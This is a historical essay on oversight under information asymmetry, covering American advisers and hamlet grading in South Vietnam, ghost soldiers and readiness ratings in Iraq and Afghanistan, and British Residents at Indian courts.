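Advisers also spent little time in the post. Robert Komer ran the American side of pacification, the effort to win control of the countryside, in 1967 and 1968. His *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972) blamed short tours of duty for a "shocking lack of institutional memory". A new adviser, like a newly rotated bank examiner, often knew too little to notice what was missing. Some discoveries were accidental. Gawthorpe's *Rural Government Advisers in South Vietnam and the U.S. War Effort, 1962–1973* describes an American official in the Mekong Delta who happened upon evidence of large-scale corruption among the officials he was there to support.

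### The battle of Ap Bac

On 2 January 1963 South Vietnamese troops attacked a Viet Cong battalion at Ap Bac, a village 35 miles southwest of Saigon. They outnumbered the battalion four to one and, unlike the guerrillas, had artillery, armour and helicopters. According to the *Editorial Note* on the battle in the U.S. State Department's official documentary history, the guerrillas inflicted heavy casualties, shot down five helicopters and escaped with minor losses. Three American advisers died in the battle.

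Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, the senior adviser to the South Vietnamese 7th Division, followed the fighting from a small spotter plane. Neil Sheehan, who covered the battle as a reporter, reconstructed Vann's advice in *A Bright Shining Lie* (1988). Vann urged the captain of an armoured company to cross the rice fields at once to rescue the helicopter crews. The captain replied that he did not take orders from Americans, and took hours to get there. Vann pressed the province chief to attack with the Civil Guard, a local militia, but the chief refused. Late in the day Vann wanted paratroops to land east of the village, where the guerrillas still had a way out. General Huynh Van Cao, the corps commander, sent them to the west, and the guerrillas left to the east that night.

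Sheehan attributes this caution to Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's president, who he says had privately told Cao to avoid casualties. Some months earlier, after an operation with heavy losses, Diem reportedly summoned Cao to the palace, rebuked him and warned that more losses could prevent his promotion. Diem had already survived one attempted coup and needed loyal troops to protect him from the next. Komer also thought Diem cared more about rival factions than about beating the enemy. If Sheehan is right, a commander who took Vann's advice risked his career.

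*Lack of communication between Vietnamese and American advisers blamed for losses*, a news report from the time reposted by Real Time 1960s, partly supports him. It says American officers blamed the defeat partly on commanders' fear of reprimands for losing men or equipment, and that senior American officials had asked Diem to curb this fear. It does not mention a private instruction. Sheehan had relied on Vann as a source during the war. Other historians are less critical of the South Vietnamese. Mark Moyar, in *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), defends Diem and puts more of the blame on Vann.

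Vann's lack of authority showed two days after the battle, when a Civil Guard company failed to move into position as ordered and left an American major alone in a rice field with guerrillas nearby. The Washington Post's *Battle of Ap Bac* (1963) reports that Vann put together a rescue party of 60 Americans from his own headquarters, including cooks and signallers. They brought the major out and captured 17 guerrillas without a casualty.

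### How the defeat became a victory

In his official report, dated 9 January, Vann called the operation a failure. He blamed poor training and discipline, reluctance to take casualties and a failure to exploit air superiority. He also objected that the army never sent an officer above captain onto the battlefield. In a captured assessment, the Viet Cong attributed their success to preparation, motivation and discipline, which largely matched Vann's account.

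General Paul Harkins, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, said of Ap Bac, "Yes, I consider it a victory. We took the objective." The troops had occupied the village, but only after the guerrillas left it. Taking ground is a sensible measure of success in a war between regular armies, but at Ap Bac it was closer to counting treatments instead of cures, like the hospitals Meyer and Rowan described.

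Washington also received other accounts. On 3 January the Pentagon sent the White House a Joint Staff memorandum for President Kennedy, which suggested that the press had exaggerated the damage and said the troops were still in contact with the enemy. But the next day the American army's Pacific command reported a bloody and costly battle that would raise the enemy's morale. On 7 January Kennedy learned from a newspaper article by Sheehan that advisers had accused the infantry of refusing to advance, and asked about it. His staff forwarded a report by Harkins that admitted errors and praised the helicopter crews' courage. Harkins had written it five days before the date on Vann's report, and Kennedy received it before Vann had formally made his case.

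Harkins also publicly defended the South Vietnamese soldier's courage. Real Time 1960s' *Gen Harkins defends South Vietnamese troops* points out that many advisers respected the ordinary soldiers and blamed their leaders, not a lack of courage. Harkins was therefore answering an easier charge than the one in Vann's report. The body count was also in doubt. The first Real Time 1960s article gives more than 100 dead guerrillas, which is hard to reconcile with the State Department's "minor losses".

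Information was lost in two places. Vann could see that commanders avoided casualties, but he had no access to Diem's private instructions to them. Superiors with a more hopeful view of the war then played down Vann's written account of what he had seen. Better access to the South Vietnamese would have helped only with the first problem.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, noticed the conflicting reports and sent a team to investigate. According to Sheehan, Vann was due to brief the Joint Chiefs himself when he came home that summer, but they cancelled the briefing at the last moment.

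### Grading the hamlets

In January 1967, at the request of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, the American mission introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which depended less on any one general's opinion. Each month, the adviser in each district graded every hamlet there from A to E on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defences, and nine concerned development, such as schools, clinics and public works. He also answered questions about particular problems, including taxation by the Viet Cong and misconduct by friendly troops. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

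A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its letter grades, with letters counting from 5 for an A down to 1 for an E. An A meant complete pacification and a D meant very little pacification. The Viet Cong's own hamlets had a separate category.

An average can hide a good deal. Suppose a hamlet has a good school and clinic but the Viet Cong come every night, so the adviser gives it a B on all nine development indicators and a D on all nine for security. Its score is

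(9 × 4 + 9 × 2) ÷ 18 = 3,

which is a C, the same grade as a hamlet with a C on everything.

Some advisers had 80 hamlets each, which made them responsible for 80 × 18 = 1,440 letters a month on top of their other duties.

The army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company, to find out how reliable the results were. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) questioned advisers in 40 districts, starting in August 1967. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The residents had no reason to connect the students with the Americans' visit. Analysts then graded the hamlets from the interviews and compared their grades with the advisers'.

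Most of the 40 advisers relied heavily on the people they were checking. Thirty named the district chief as a source, and 18 named village or hamlet chiefs. In 70% of districts, advisers said they had only Vietnamese sources and their own observation. A district chief usually knew his district far better than an American did, but a bad grade reflected on him.

Thirty-six advisers also used their own knowledge of the district, which was often incomplete. Of the 39 who gave figures, 13 visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets. Advisers saw the least of districts where the Viet Cong were most dangerous. Of the 11 who thought security in their district was poor, seven visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets.

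### How reliable were the grades?

Pool and colleagues measured agreement with correlation coefficients, which are 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Advisers' grades compared with | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' accounts | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The analysts' own judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers' accounts | 0.07 | – | – |

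Advisers agreed moderately well with the other raters about security but poorly about development, where they were also more optimistic. The advisers' overall grades had almost no relation to what villagers said. The adviser's grade came within one letter of the villagers' in 69% of hamlets, but by the study's calculation, chance alone would have produced 67%. Chance agreement was this high because 82% of the hamlets in the sample had a B or a C.

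These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the advisers. Villagers could comment on fewer than half of the system's 35 topics, and the analysts had to use judgement to convert their answers into grades. Errors in both sets of ratings lower the correlation between them, even if both are roughly right. But the relatively good agreement with hamlet chiefs is less impressive than it looks, because many advisers had got their information from the chiefs. The students also could not work in hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the study could not check the grades there.

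Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" from the national level down to the district level, particularly for security, but not for individual indicators in a single hamlet. Averaged over a district, the adviser's grades were within one letter of the analysts' in 20 of the 28 districts, more than one letter higher in seven, and more than one lower in one. They argued that a steady bias towards optimism would not affect trends. This is true only if the bias is steady, but advisers changed most grades at the beginning and in the middle of their tours, so a hamlet could appear to improve because a new adviser had arrived. They proposed using an asterisk to mark changes that reflected the adviser's opinion rather than events in the hamlet.

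The study found no evidence that advisers inflated their grades over time. Provincial officials all denied using the scores to judge an adviser's performance, though they had an obvious reason to deny it. No countrywide rules existed for judging district advisers, and the study warned that the scores might be used instead as they became more prominent. It recommended that the army reward candour and accuracy rather than progress. It also warned that if headquarters paid more attention to the system, advisers might take this as a demand for better numbers. In 1967 the system received little attention in most provinces. Staff above district level used the results mainly for briefings, and some of them did not trust the ratings.

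A later statistical study, *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)*, found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95% of the variation the indicators shared, so the long form contained less separate information than its length suggested. According to Hunt, in *New Directions*, the Nixon White House considered the system's findings vague and knew that Saigon's claims based on the scores met with scepticism. By then a reader in Washington had a grade for almost every hamlet in the country but could not tell which grades came from a visit and which from the district chief.

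### Why Washington seldom used its leverage

Komer argued that Washington had broadly understood Saigon's weaknesses but failed to make its ally correct them. He did not think a lack of information was the main problem. He drew heavily on the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, which leaked in 1971. The Papers criticise American reluctance to compel better performance. Komer agreed, but added that officials had tried harder than most people realised.

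Elbridge Durbrow, the ambassador from 1957 to 1961, pressed Diem so hard on corruption and reform that Diem nearly expelled him. In early 1961 the Kennedy administration held back new aid for some months to get reforms, then gave up and decided to win Diem's confidence instead. It tried again that autumn, asking him to reorganise his government and army in return for more support. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist and ambassador to India, visited Saigon and predicted that Diem would not reform because he could not give up power without losing office. The administration soon dropped its demands.

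By 1963 Ap Bac was one of many reasons for doubting Diem, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Battle Of Ap Bac*. That October the Americans suspended some economic aid. The new ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, thought Diem was beginning to respond. But the suspension also encouraged generals who were already plotting against Diem, and they overthrew and killed him in November. The government then changed six more times by June 1965. American officials who had worried that pressure would bring down their ally could now point to Diem's overthrow.

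In December 1964, Maxwell Taylor, Lodge's successor, tried once more, telling the prime minister that the United States would not attack North Vietnam until Saigon took nine specific steps. The generals moved against the civilian government, and when Taylor reprimanded them, they nearly had him expelled. The United States began bombing the North anyway in early 1965 and sent its own combat troops, eventually about 550,000 of them.

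This commitment made American threats less believable, because Washington's strongest threat was to leave and each new division it sent made leaving harder. In Komer's words, "We became their prisoners rather than they ours". Taylor had predicted that Saigon would hand over more of the fighting once Americans were willing to do it.

Washington also declined to take joint command, although an American general had commanded South Korean forces in the Korean War. In 1964 a State Department official proposed placing Americans inside the Saigon government at every level, as participants instead of advisers. Lodge and General William Westmoreland, who succeeded Harkins, opposed the proposal. The main objection was that joint command would look like colonialism. France had ruled Vietnam until 1954, and the communists were already presenting the Americans as its heirs.

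Taylor gave the best defence of restraint. He had learned in Korea that Asian allies resented looking like American puppets and responded well when Americans treated them as equals. He admitted that he and his colleagues knew little about the Vietnamese they dealt with or the relationships among them. Advisers who cannot tell who is loyal to whom may remove a thief and strengthen someone worse. Taylor still thought it proper to criticise officials in private and press for free access to the government's data.

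Dennis Duncanson, a member of the British advisory mission, thought instead that the Americans had pushed for political reform and a large army when South Vietnam most needed competent administrators. If he was right, harder pressure could have won the wrong concessions.

Komer replied that greater interference would hardly have looked more colonial than half a million foreign soldiers. He also noted that the South Vietnamese government fully mobilised only in 1968, after the communists' Tet offensive and the first signs that America was reducing its role. This is good evidence that fear of losing support could move the government to act, but it does not show that a threat would have worked in 1961, when the government was weaker and had not just been frightened by an offensive.

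### Removing officials

Smaller threats were easier to carry out. From late 1963, the American aid agency's province advisers had to sign for supplies jointly with Vietnamese officials, so an adviser could refuse to release cement or food that he expected someone to steal. Field advisers liked this veto, but a new director abandoned it in June 1965. He soon regretted the decision, but the State Department opposed restoring the veto, arguing that it would make the Vietnamese less independent.

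That September the agency withdrew its staff and support from Binh Tuy province because the province chief was misusing its funds. Saigon soon removed him. Newspapers reported the withdrawal, and Lodge, by then ambassador again, told the agency not to do this again. The military was even more cautious. In April 1966 Westmoreland rejected a proposal to withhold supplies from South Vietnamese units even as a last resort.

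In 1967 the Americans combined their civilian and military pacification advisers in one organisation, Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS), with Komer in charge. By 1969 it had about 7,500 advisers, 1,100 of them civilians, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2015). CORDS cut off aid to Bien Hoa province for 11 weeks over misuse similar to that in Binh Tuy. It also withdrew support from police companies that officials were using for the wrong purposes, until the misuse was corrected.

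CORDS used its advisers' reports more systematically than its predecessors had. Its staff collected dossiers on incompetent or corrupt province and district chiefs and repeatedly urged Saigon to replace them. In late 1967 they designed a campaign that succeeded in removing the chief of Go Cong province, and they ran a similar one in Kien Giang. In early 1968 CORDS approved a standard procedure for such cases. Komer says the hamlet grades also helped, because a poor report gave Americans something specific to show a minister.

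A dossier had several advantages over a general demand for reform. It described what one named man had done, and Saigon could act on it without changing its constitution or losing face. It also gave advisers a reason to write down bad news, since somebody might now use it. The threat behind it was believable because Washington could suspend supplies to one province without abandoning the war.

Komer calls the success rate between 1967 and 1972 "respectable" but gives no figures. He was describing his own organisation and admits that he can hardly be objective about it. During the war he had "bubbled with optimism" as a spokesman, according to The American Interest (2006). Osborne (2012), in *The Critical Capability*, a Marine Corps officer's thesis, also judges the CORDS district teams a success.

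A more sceptical account in the Foreign Service Journal (2016) describes the anti-corruption drive that CORDS began in late 1967 as the most sustained American attempt of its kind, but one that met serious obstacles. Corruption was part of how South Vietnam's political system worked, so the officials who could have ended it stood to lose money and power by doing so. An adviser with a good enough dossier might get a province chief dismissed, but Saigon still chose his replacement.

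## American advisers in Iraq and Afghanistan

After 2001 the United States tried to build new armies in Iraq and Afghanistan, both of which it had invaded. It spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces between 2003 and 2011, according to *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2022), Rachel Metz's study of American military advice. It allocated nearly $90 billion to Afghanistan's security forces from 2002 onwards, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). SIGAR was an independent agency that Congress created in 2008 to audit American spending in Afghanistan. As in South Vietnam, American advisers worked beside local officers whom they could not command. In both countries, they could not reliably establish how many soldiers their ally had.

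### Soldiers on paper

A "ghost soldier" draws army pay but never reports for duty. Suppose a battalion has 600 names on its payroll and 400 men in its barracks, and each man earns $200 a month. If the commander controls the pay, he can pocket

200 × $200 = $40,000

every month. Some ghosts are invented names. Others are soldiers who died or deserted and whose commanders never reported it. NDTV described another kind in Iraq, living men who gave their officers part of their wages in return for staying at home.

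On 30 November 2014 Haider al-Abadi, Iraq's new prime minister, announced that an investigation had found 50,000 fictitious names in four military units, and he abolished the posts. Two unnamed officials told The Jordan Times that the government had prevented more than $47 million of improper military spending that November, mostly on salaries. If all of that had been pay for the 50,000 names, it would have come to about $940 each for the month.

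The figure of 50,000 ghost soldiers is probably rough. Al Arabiya's *Probe uncovers 50,000 ‘ghost soldiers’* (2014) noted that 50,000 men would almost fill four divisions. The Jordan Times described the four units as divisions, which, taken literally, would mean they were nearly empty. Reports also differ on how the ghost soldiers were found. The Independent reported a headcount on payday, while Abadi's spokesman told NDTV that the names came from a search of military documents.

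Six months earlier, Islamic State fighters had taken the city of Mosul from Iraqi forces. DW's *Iraq's phantom army* (2014) put the fighters at 1,200 and the Iraqi soldiers at 60,000, but questioned whether the 60,000 had existed. American advisers had left Iraq in 2011, so they cannot be blamed for missing any payroll fraud after that. But dozens of former advisers described corruption in their Iraqi units, and Metz calls the ghost soldiers from the advisers' time there well known.

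In Afghanistan the United States paid many of the wages itself. It had provided more than $2.3 billion for army pay since 2009, according to SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015). The NATO mission reported the army's strength as 169,203 in January 2015, but SIGAR found minimal oversight of the data. SIGAR's *Afghan National Police* (2015) found that more than $300 million a year in police pay was based on data that had been only partially verified or reconciled.

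The best-known provincial estimate came from Helmand, in the south. SIGAR (2016) quoted the new police chief as saying that 40 to 50% of the roughly 26,000 soldiers and police assigned there, or 10,400 to 13,000 people, did not exist. He had just taken over in a province that was losing ground to the Taliban, so he had some reason to stress how few men he had inherited. 1TV News reported that SIGAR raised the problem again in 2020, in Kandahar, Zabul, Helmand and Uruzgan provinces.

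National estimates were no more precise. Officially, the Afghan army and police had about 320,000 members in 2016, but Stars and Stripes cited an Associated Press report that the true number was probably less than half that. If neither the Afghan government nor the Americans could say which figure was closer to the truth, a general planning the defence of a province was partly guessing how many troops he had.

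### Where the advisers were

An adviser who lives with a battalion can count its soldiers in person. In Iraq, teams of about ten or eleven Americans worked with divisions, brigades and battalions, so some advisers could do this. In Afghanistan, the NATO mission that began in 2015 concentrated on the ministries and the army's regional corps. SIGAR notes that the police had no dedicated foreign advisers below the regional zone level. Advisers at corps headquarters saw strength reports that had passed through several officers, any of whom might have been taking a share of the pay for missing soldiers.

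The Taliban captured the provincial capital of Kunduz within nine months of the change, and the Afghan army corps in Helmand collapsed. In 2018 the US Army sent a specialised brigade to work with Afghan units below corps level again. Keeping advisers at headquarters was safer for them and suited a US government trying to bring troops home, but it removed the people who could most easily have checked the payroll.

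As in South Vietnam, advisers left too soon. Members of the Iraq teams typically served for 12 months but spent only about nine of them advising. According to an official Army history quoted by Metz, they had eight days of training specifically for the job. In Afghanistan, SIGAR found that advisers often had little or no preparation and left without a proper handover. A new adviser might need months to learn that only 400 of the 600 men on a list usually turned up.

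### Fingerprints and payroll

The Americans' remedy was an electronic payroll that would pay only people with valid identification numbers. Officials would give a soldier a number after recording his biometric data, meaning physical features such as fingerprints, which an officer could not invent as he could a name.

By 2016 the Pentagon was reporting that roughly 90% of Afghan police and 70 to 80% of soldiers had been registered, according to Stars and Stripes. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, warned that such measures could work only with accurate figures for the size of the forces, RFE/RL (2016) reported. Without those figures, the registration rates are unreliable, because they are percentages of the total force.

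The Americans hired a contractor to build the Afghan Personnel and Pay System. When the command began to count only people whom this system had biometrically validated, the recorded size of the army and air force fell by 9,554 from the previous quarter, and that of the police by nearly 25,000, according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghanistan security forces strength at lowest level since 2015, US watchdog says*. Task & Purpose (2020) put the number of names removed at 42,000, about a tenth of the force. The new count was an improvement, though the names removed may have included real soldiers who had not yet enrolled.

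The payroll system still had gaps. In response to the DoD Inspector General's audit *Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019), the American command promised to check the identification numbers, physically inspect personnel records, and either obtain the system's missing connections from the contractor or seek compensation. But SIGAR (2022) found that the command had not enforced the contract, which required the payroll to connect to the Afghan biometric and finance systems. SIGAR reported in 2023 that the payroll's controls also did not prevent people from entering fictitious records.

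The payroll was a poor version of the register in the 200-document example, because people could still add false entries to it. Even a perfect version would have caught only some ghosts, because a man who pays his officer to let him stay at home has real fingerprints and a valid number. SIGAR's investigators also found policemen who were still drawing pay after resigning or losing their jobs. To find these people, somebody has to visit the unit and compare the list with the men present, preferably on a day the commander did not choose.

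The checks were unfinished when the Taliban took 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days in August 2021. SIGAR's account of the collapse begins with the American decision to withdraw, which destroyed morale and took away the air support and maintenance that Afghan forces relied on. It lists corruption among the deeper weaknesses but does not treat ghost soldiers as the main cause. SIGAR also found that, even before the collapse, the United States could not fully account for the personnel it had trained.

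### Ratings that stayed green

Besides headcounts, Washington wanted to know which units could fight, and it relied on ratings to judge this. In Iraq, advisers completed Transition Readiness Assessments, forms with colour-coded categories and boxes for comments. One adviser recalled that headquarters asked whether the local forces were fully manned. They were, but the men included militiamen who attacked the population and took support from Iran. He could write this in the comment box, but he still had to rate the category green because the unit met the criterion.

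As with the hamlet grades in South Vietnam, the people who supplied the ratings knew more than the summary showed. Advisers whom Metz interviewed called the assessments "trash" and worse. A former commander of the training mission admitted choosing measures that made the Iraqi forces appear to be progressing. These were mostly counts, such as soldiers trained and rifles issued, even if many of the soldiers had since deserted and the rifles had been sold.

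SIGAR found the same preference in Afghanistan. From 2005 onwards, American measures there concentrated on what the coalition supplied and produced, and they concealed bad leadership and corruption. During the surge of American troops that President Obama ordered in 2009, the Pentagon changed its assessment methods five times, which SIGAR says made long-term tracking impossible. Some changes may have improved the questions, but an auditor could no longer tell whether a unit's rating had risen because the unit had improved or because the Pentagon had revised the scale. As the coalition handed over responsibility for security, the highest rating that any unit received was "independent with advisors", although the declared aim was a force that could operate without advisers.

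In October 2017 SIGAR reported that the American command had classified its assessments of Afghan units, along with figures for their casualties, strength and attrition. SIGAR could still show the figures to Congress in a classified annex, and the command later made some of them public again. The command had a fair reason to hide which units were weak, though the Taliban could often find out by attacking them. American voters had no other source for this information. In 2019 the command also stopped assessing which districts the government and the Taliban controlled, which SIGAR had published regularly.

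Gene Aloise, SIGAR's last head, said in December 2025 that its quarterly reports had shown the Taliban taking more and more districts. "You could predict the future based on what we were saying," he told reporters (Defense One, 2025). That claim is fair for the years when SIGAR had the district figures, but it is harder to reconcile with SIGAR's own finding that weak assessment had prevented a clear picture of conditions on the ground. Both may be true, since a reader could see that the Taliban were gaining ground without being able to tell which army corps would hold.

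SIGAR had stronger legal protection than any AI evaluator, and no department head could cancel its audits. It made nearly 1,500 recommendations and identified at least $26 billion in waste, according to its *Final Report* (2025). But it still needed the departments' cooperation, and when it investigated the collapse, the Pentagon and State Department denied it access to their staff and mostly declined to answer its questions. SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026. The Afghanistan War Commission, a separate inquiry whose final report is due in August 2027, is still asking the government to release material, according to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026).

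### Finding out and following through

Economists call relationships like these principal-agent problems. A principal, here Washington, pays an agent to do a job, but the agent has his own aims and knows more than the principal about what he is doing. *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker 2018) applies this to military aid. An American general wants the ally's army to fight well, while the ally's president, like Diem in South Vietnam, may worry more about a coup. One retired Iraqi general told Metz that nobody in the new army had wanted it to be strong.

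Biddle and colleagues conclude that aid of this kind can achieve only modest gains, and only if American policy is "intrusive and conditional", which it seldom is. The battalion commander with 200 ghosts shows why it has to be both. Let G be what he gains, p the chance that the Americans find out, and L what he loses if they do. If he cares only about money, he will stop when

p × L > G.

The commander gains $40,000 a month from ghost soldiers, who exist only on the payroll. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $400,000 to deter him. Intrusive advisers raise that chance, so a smaller penalty is enough. But if they discover every ghost soldier and the aid continues as before, there is no penalty and the commander keeps the money.

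Biddle and colleagues argue that the Americans in Iraq usually lacked the means to monitor their partners and the credibility to threaten them. Metz disagrees, arguing that advisers saw the abuses clearly and had plenty of leverage, but that the US Army did not want to use it.

She arranges an adviser's methods in four steps. He can teach his counterpart how to do something, or persuade him that it is worth doing. If neither works, he can make aid conditional on the counterpart doing it, or the Americans can take command and do it themselves. To deal with ghost soldiers, an adviser might explain how to keep an accurate roll, appeal to the commander's pride in his unit, and then report him to a senior American, who could withhold support from the brigade until the commander corrected the roll or lost his job. American advisers had used this last method in the Korean War.

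American advisers in Iraq almost never went beyond persuasion. Metz drew on declassified military records, 317 oral histories from former advisers, and more than 100 interviews of her own, including 14 with retired Iraqi generals. General George Casey, who commanded the coalition from 2004 to early 2007, met Nouri al-Maliki, then prime minister, three times a week to build a relationship. He urged Maliki to accept competent Sunni officers and to stop giving orders directly to units, with little success. When Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, asked for more pressure, Casey refused because he saw his job as advising a sovereign government.

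General David Petraeus was the main exception. When an earlier prime minister wanted personal control of Iraq's special forces, Petraeus said he would cut off their money, and the prime minister backed down. In 2007 and 2008 he refused to re-equip police commando brigades until the government replaced commanders he considered corrupt or incompetent. The government removed many of the worst, but Petraeus's successors went back to persuasion.

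Metz attributes this to the Army's own interests. The Army sees itself as a fighting force, promotes officers mainly for combat, and wants to run its advisory missions without politicians interfering. A public quarrel with an ally might attract politicians' attention, and suspending a training programme disrupts the Army's routines, while friendly relations can be reported as progress. The Army therefore taught advisers that friendship worked and threats backfired. To prepare, advisers held practice dinners with Iraqi food and read T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who advised Arab rebels in the First World War.

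She has strong evidence that advisers knew abuses were happening. Petraeus also made his first threat before the extra troops of 2007 arrived, so better monitoring during that surge cannot explain it. But an adviser could know that a battalion had ghost soldiers without knowing how many, or which names to strike off. Advisers may also remember their suspicions as firmer than they were. And the argument fits Afghanistan after 2014 less well, because many units there had no adviser. The Americans lacked information in some places and the will to act on it in others, so improving only one would have left much of the problem in place.

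### When clients give way

A critic could reply that persuasion failed because the clients were hopeless, and that threats would have failed too. Metz accepts that the United States gives the most military aid to states with the weakest institutions. This makes simple comparisons between countries misleading, just as a hospital that takes the sickest patients may have more deaths than a worse hospital.

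One way around this is to study a single client over time. In *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, Ladwig (2016) studied El Salvador, whose government fought left-wing guerrillas with American support from 1979 to 1992. He identified 16 episodes in which Washington tried to change Salvadoran policy, according to a review by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars. He then compared aid given freely to earn goodwill with aid that depended on specific changes, and found that strict conditions were crucial to getting the government to comply. Ladwig's *The Forgotten Front* (2017) extends the argument to the Philippines and to South Vietnam under Diem, and concludes that withholding aid is often a better way to help a government than supporting it unconditionally.

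The Salvadoran attempts all involved the same client government, so its general weakness cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. Timing still could, because American officials chose when to set conditions and may have done so when the government was unusually desperate or already half willing to comply. Sixteen episodes are too few to rule this out. Casey and Petraeus can be compared in a similar way, since both dealt with Maliki's government, but Petraeus had more troops and a more frightened ally.

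In Afghanistan, the Americans sometimes avoided the question of compliance by doing the work themselves. According to SIGAR, they took over some processes to prevent corruption, which left the Afghans reliant on American forces and without real responsibility for their own logistics.

The Afghan government did sometimes yield to threats. In 2020 the United States promised the Taliban the release of 5,000 prisoners whom the Afghan government held. Kabul objected that it was giving up one of its last bargaining chips, but agreed under pressure, including a threat to withhold aid, according to a senior Afghan official whom SIGAR interviewed. Most of those released reportedly went back to the war. The United States had evidently made believable threats, but it used them to win a concession that weakened its ally.

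By the end of 2006, American officials had already threatened to withhold funding unless the Afghan government agreed to expand its police force from 60,000 officers to 82,000. The government could meet that demand by adding names to a payroll, and in 2015 SIGAR still could not establish how many of the police were real.

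## Foreign officials with powers inside the governments they watched

American officials could threaten to cut off aid to Afghanistan, but they still had to ask the Afghans how many police there were. Some earlier foreign officials had less need to ask, because they handled the local government's letters, assessed its taxes or commanded its army. These powers gave them better information, most reliably when their own staff produced the records.

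| Official | Appointed by | Paid by | Could stop | Served in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Resident at an Indian court | The governor-general in Calcutta | The East India Company | The ruler's open dealings with other states | The Company, and sometimes himself |
| Inspector-general of the Chinese Maritime Customs | The Chinese government | The Chinese government, from customs revenue | The release of cargo | The Chinese government, and also foreign merchants and lenders |
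| Council of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration | Mostly organisations of European bondholders | The taxes it collected | Government spending of those taxes before bondholders received their share | The bondholders |
| American commander in Korea | The American president | The United States | South Korean troop movements and supplies | The American-led war effort |

### Residents at Indian courts

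The East India Company began as a trading company and by the 1790s governed large parts of India. Indian monarchs still ruled nearly half the subcontinent, and the Company bound many of them with treaties called subsidiary alliances. It signed one with Hyderabad in 1798 and another in 1802 with the Peshwa, the Maratha ruler at Poona. The Company promised to protect the ruler. In return he paid for Company troops stationed in his territory, dismissed other Europeans from his service and accepted a British Resident at his capital.

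The Resident supervised the ruler's relations with other states. A ruler had to involve the Company in any negotiation with a neighbour, and his official letters were supposed to go through the Resident. No American adviser in Saigon had a comparable right. But a ruler could evade this supervision by sending a polite letter through the Resident and the real message with a travelling merchant. The Resident would then have all the official correspondence without knowing what the two courts had agreed.

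The Residents' powers also varied. Those attached to the Maratha ruler Sindhia and the Rajah of Berar were essentially ambassadors, with little control over the administration (Wilkinson 2019, *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?*). But the Resident at Delhi effectively governed in the Mughal emperor's place.

To enforce a treaty, a Resident had to notice when the ruler broke it. Wilkinson's *Negotiating the Disinformation Order* (2023) finds that Residents had less trouble collecting intelligence than deciding how to use it. Residents worked out elaborate ways to detect forged letters. They distrusted rumours, which might be gossip or planted by an enemy, but could not always ignore them. A Resident had much more to read than an adviser who depended on one district chief, but he could not easily tell which parts were true.

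### Secretaries and newswriters

Much of a Resident's information came through his munshi, an Indian secretary who translated and drafted letters in Persian, the language of diplomacy, and knew how to behave at court. Some munshis stayed much longer than any American adviser in Vietnam or Iraq. Wilkinson cites one who served one Resident, John Baillie, for 30 years. Munshis could also learn things from friends. Before the Company's war with Tipu Sultan of Mysore in 1799, the munshi at Poona heard from a friend in a rival ruler's service that the Peshwa and Sindhia were plotting to attack Hyderabad and ally with Tipu. The Resident could hardly have learned this from the letters the Peshwa chose to show him.

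But a Resident who depended on his munshi could not easily check him. Wilkinson's thesis, *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, stresses that Residents relied on Indian elites and administrators who had interests of their own. A court could try to influence a Resident through his staff. At Poona, the Peshwa gave the Residency's Indian agent a valuable post governing a province, until a new Resident, Mountstuart Elphinstone, made the agent choose between his two employers. The Company dismissed another agent, Syud Ruzzee Khan, for corrupt practices. Some such accusations may have been false, since a court could get rid of a well-informed munshi by persuading the British that he took bribes.

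Residents also used newswriters, who sent regular reports of what happened at a court. The Mughal emperors had appointed such writers long before the British arrived. Fisher (1993), in *The Office of Akhbār Nawīs*, describes how the Company and its Residents took control of the office and changed its purpose. In the 1760s the Company had asked friendly Indian notables to send it news. Later it had salaried Residents, newswriters and a fast relay post. Fisher's figures suggest how much the post mattered. A Maratha messenger covered about 60 kilometres a day between Delhi and Poona, some 1,300 kilometres apart, while the Company's relays covered nearly 200. The same journey would take

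1,300 ÷ 60 ≈ 22 days by messenger, and 1,300 ÷ 200 ≈ 7 days by relay.

Indian rulers understood the value of news too. In the late 1770s the Marathas tried to block newsletters about their movements. The kingdom of Awadh, in the north, fought to keep a courier network that still linked it with 14 cities in 1839. The Company then ordered the network abolished and let the ruler send his letters free of charge through the Company's own post, which meant handing them to the people he might most want to keep them from.

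A newswriter at court could record only what people said in front of him, so a ruler could hold sensitive conversations in the women's quarters or while out hunting. Residents therefore also cultivated the ruler's brothers, uncles and nephews as informants. These relatives could be useful, but many wanted the throne or a larger allowance, which gave them a reason to make the ruler look disloyal.

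The Company had trouble overseeing the Residents as well. According to Wilkinson, they sometimes misrepresented their own activities to their superiors to protect their authority. In the early 1820s Charles Metcalfe, a new Resident at Hyderabad, objected to the high-interest loans that a local British-run bank was making to the ruler. People connected with the Residency had a stake in the bank, and Calcutta had relied on the Residency for years to report what was wrong with Hyderabad's finances.

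### The Peshwa's army

The Peshwa kept communicating secretly with other Maratha rulers after 1802. In June 1817 the Company imposed a harsher treaty, which made him withdraw his agents from other courts and deal with foreign powers only through the Resident.

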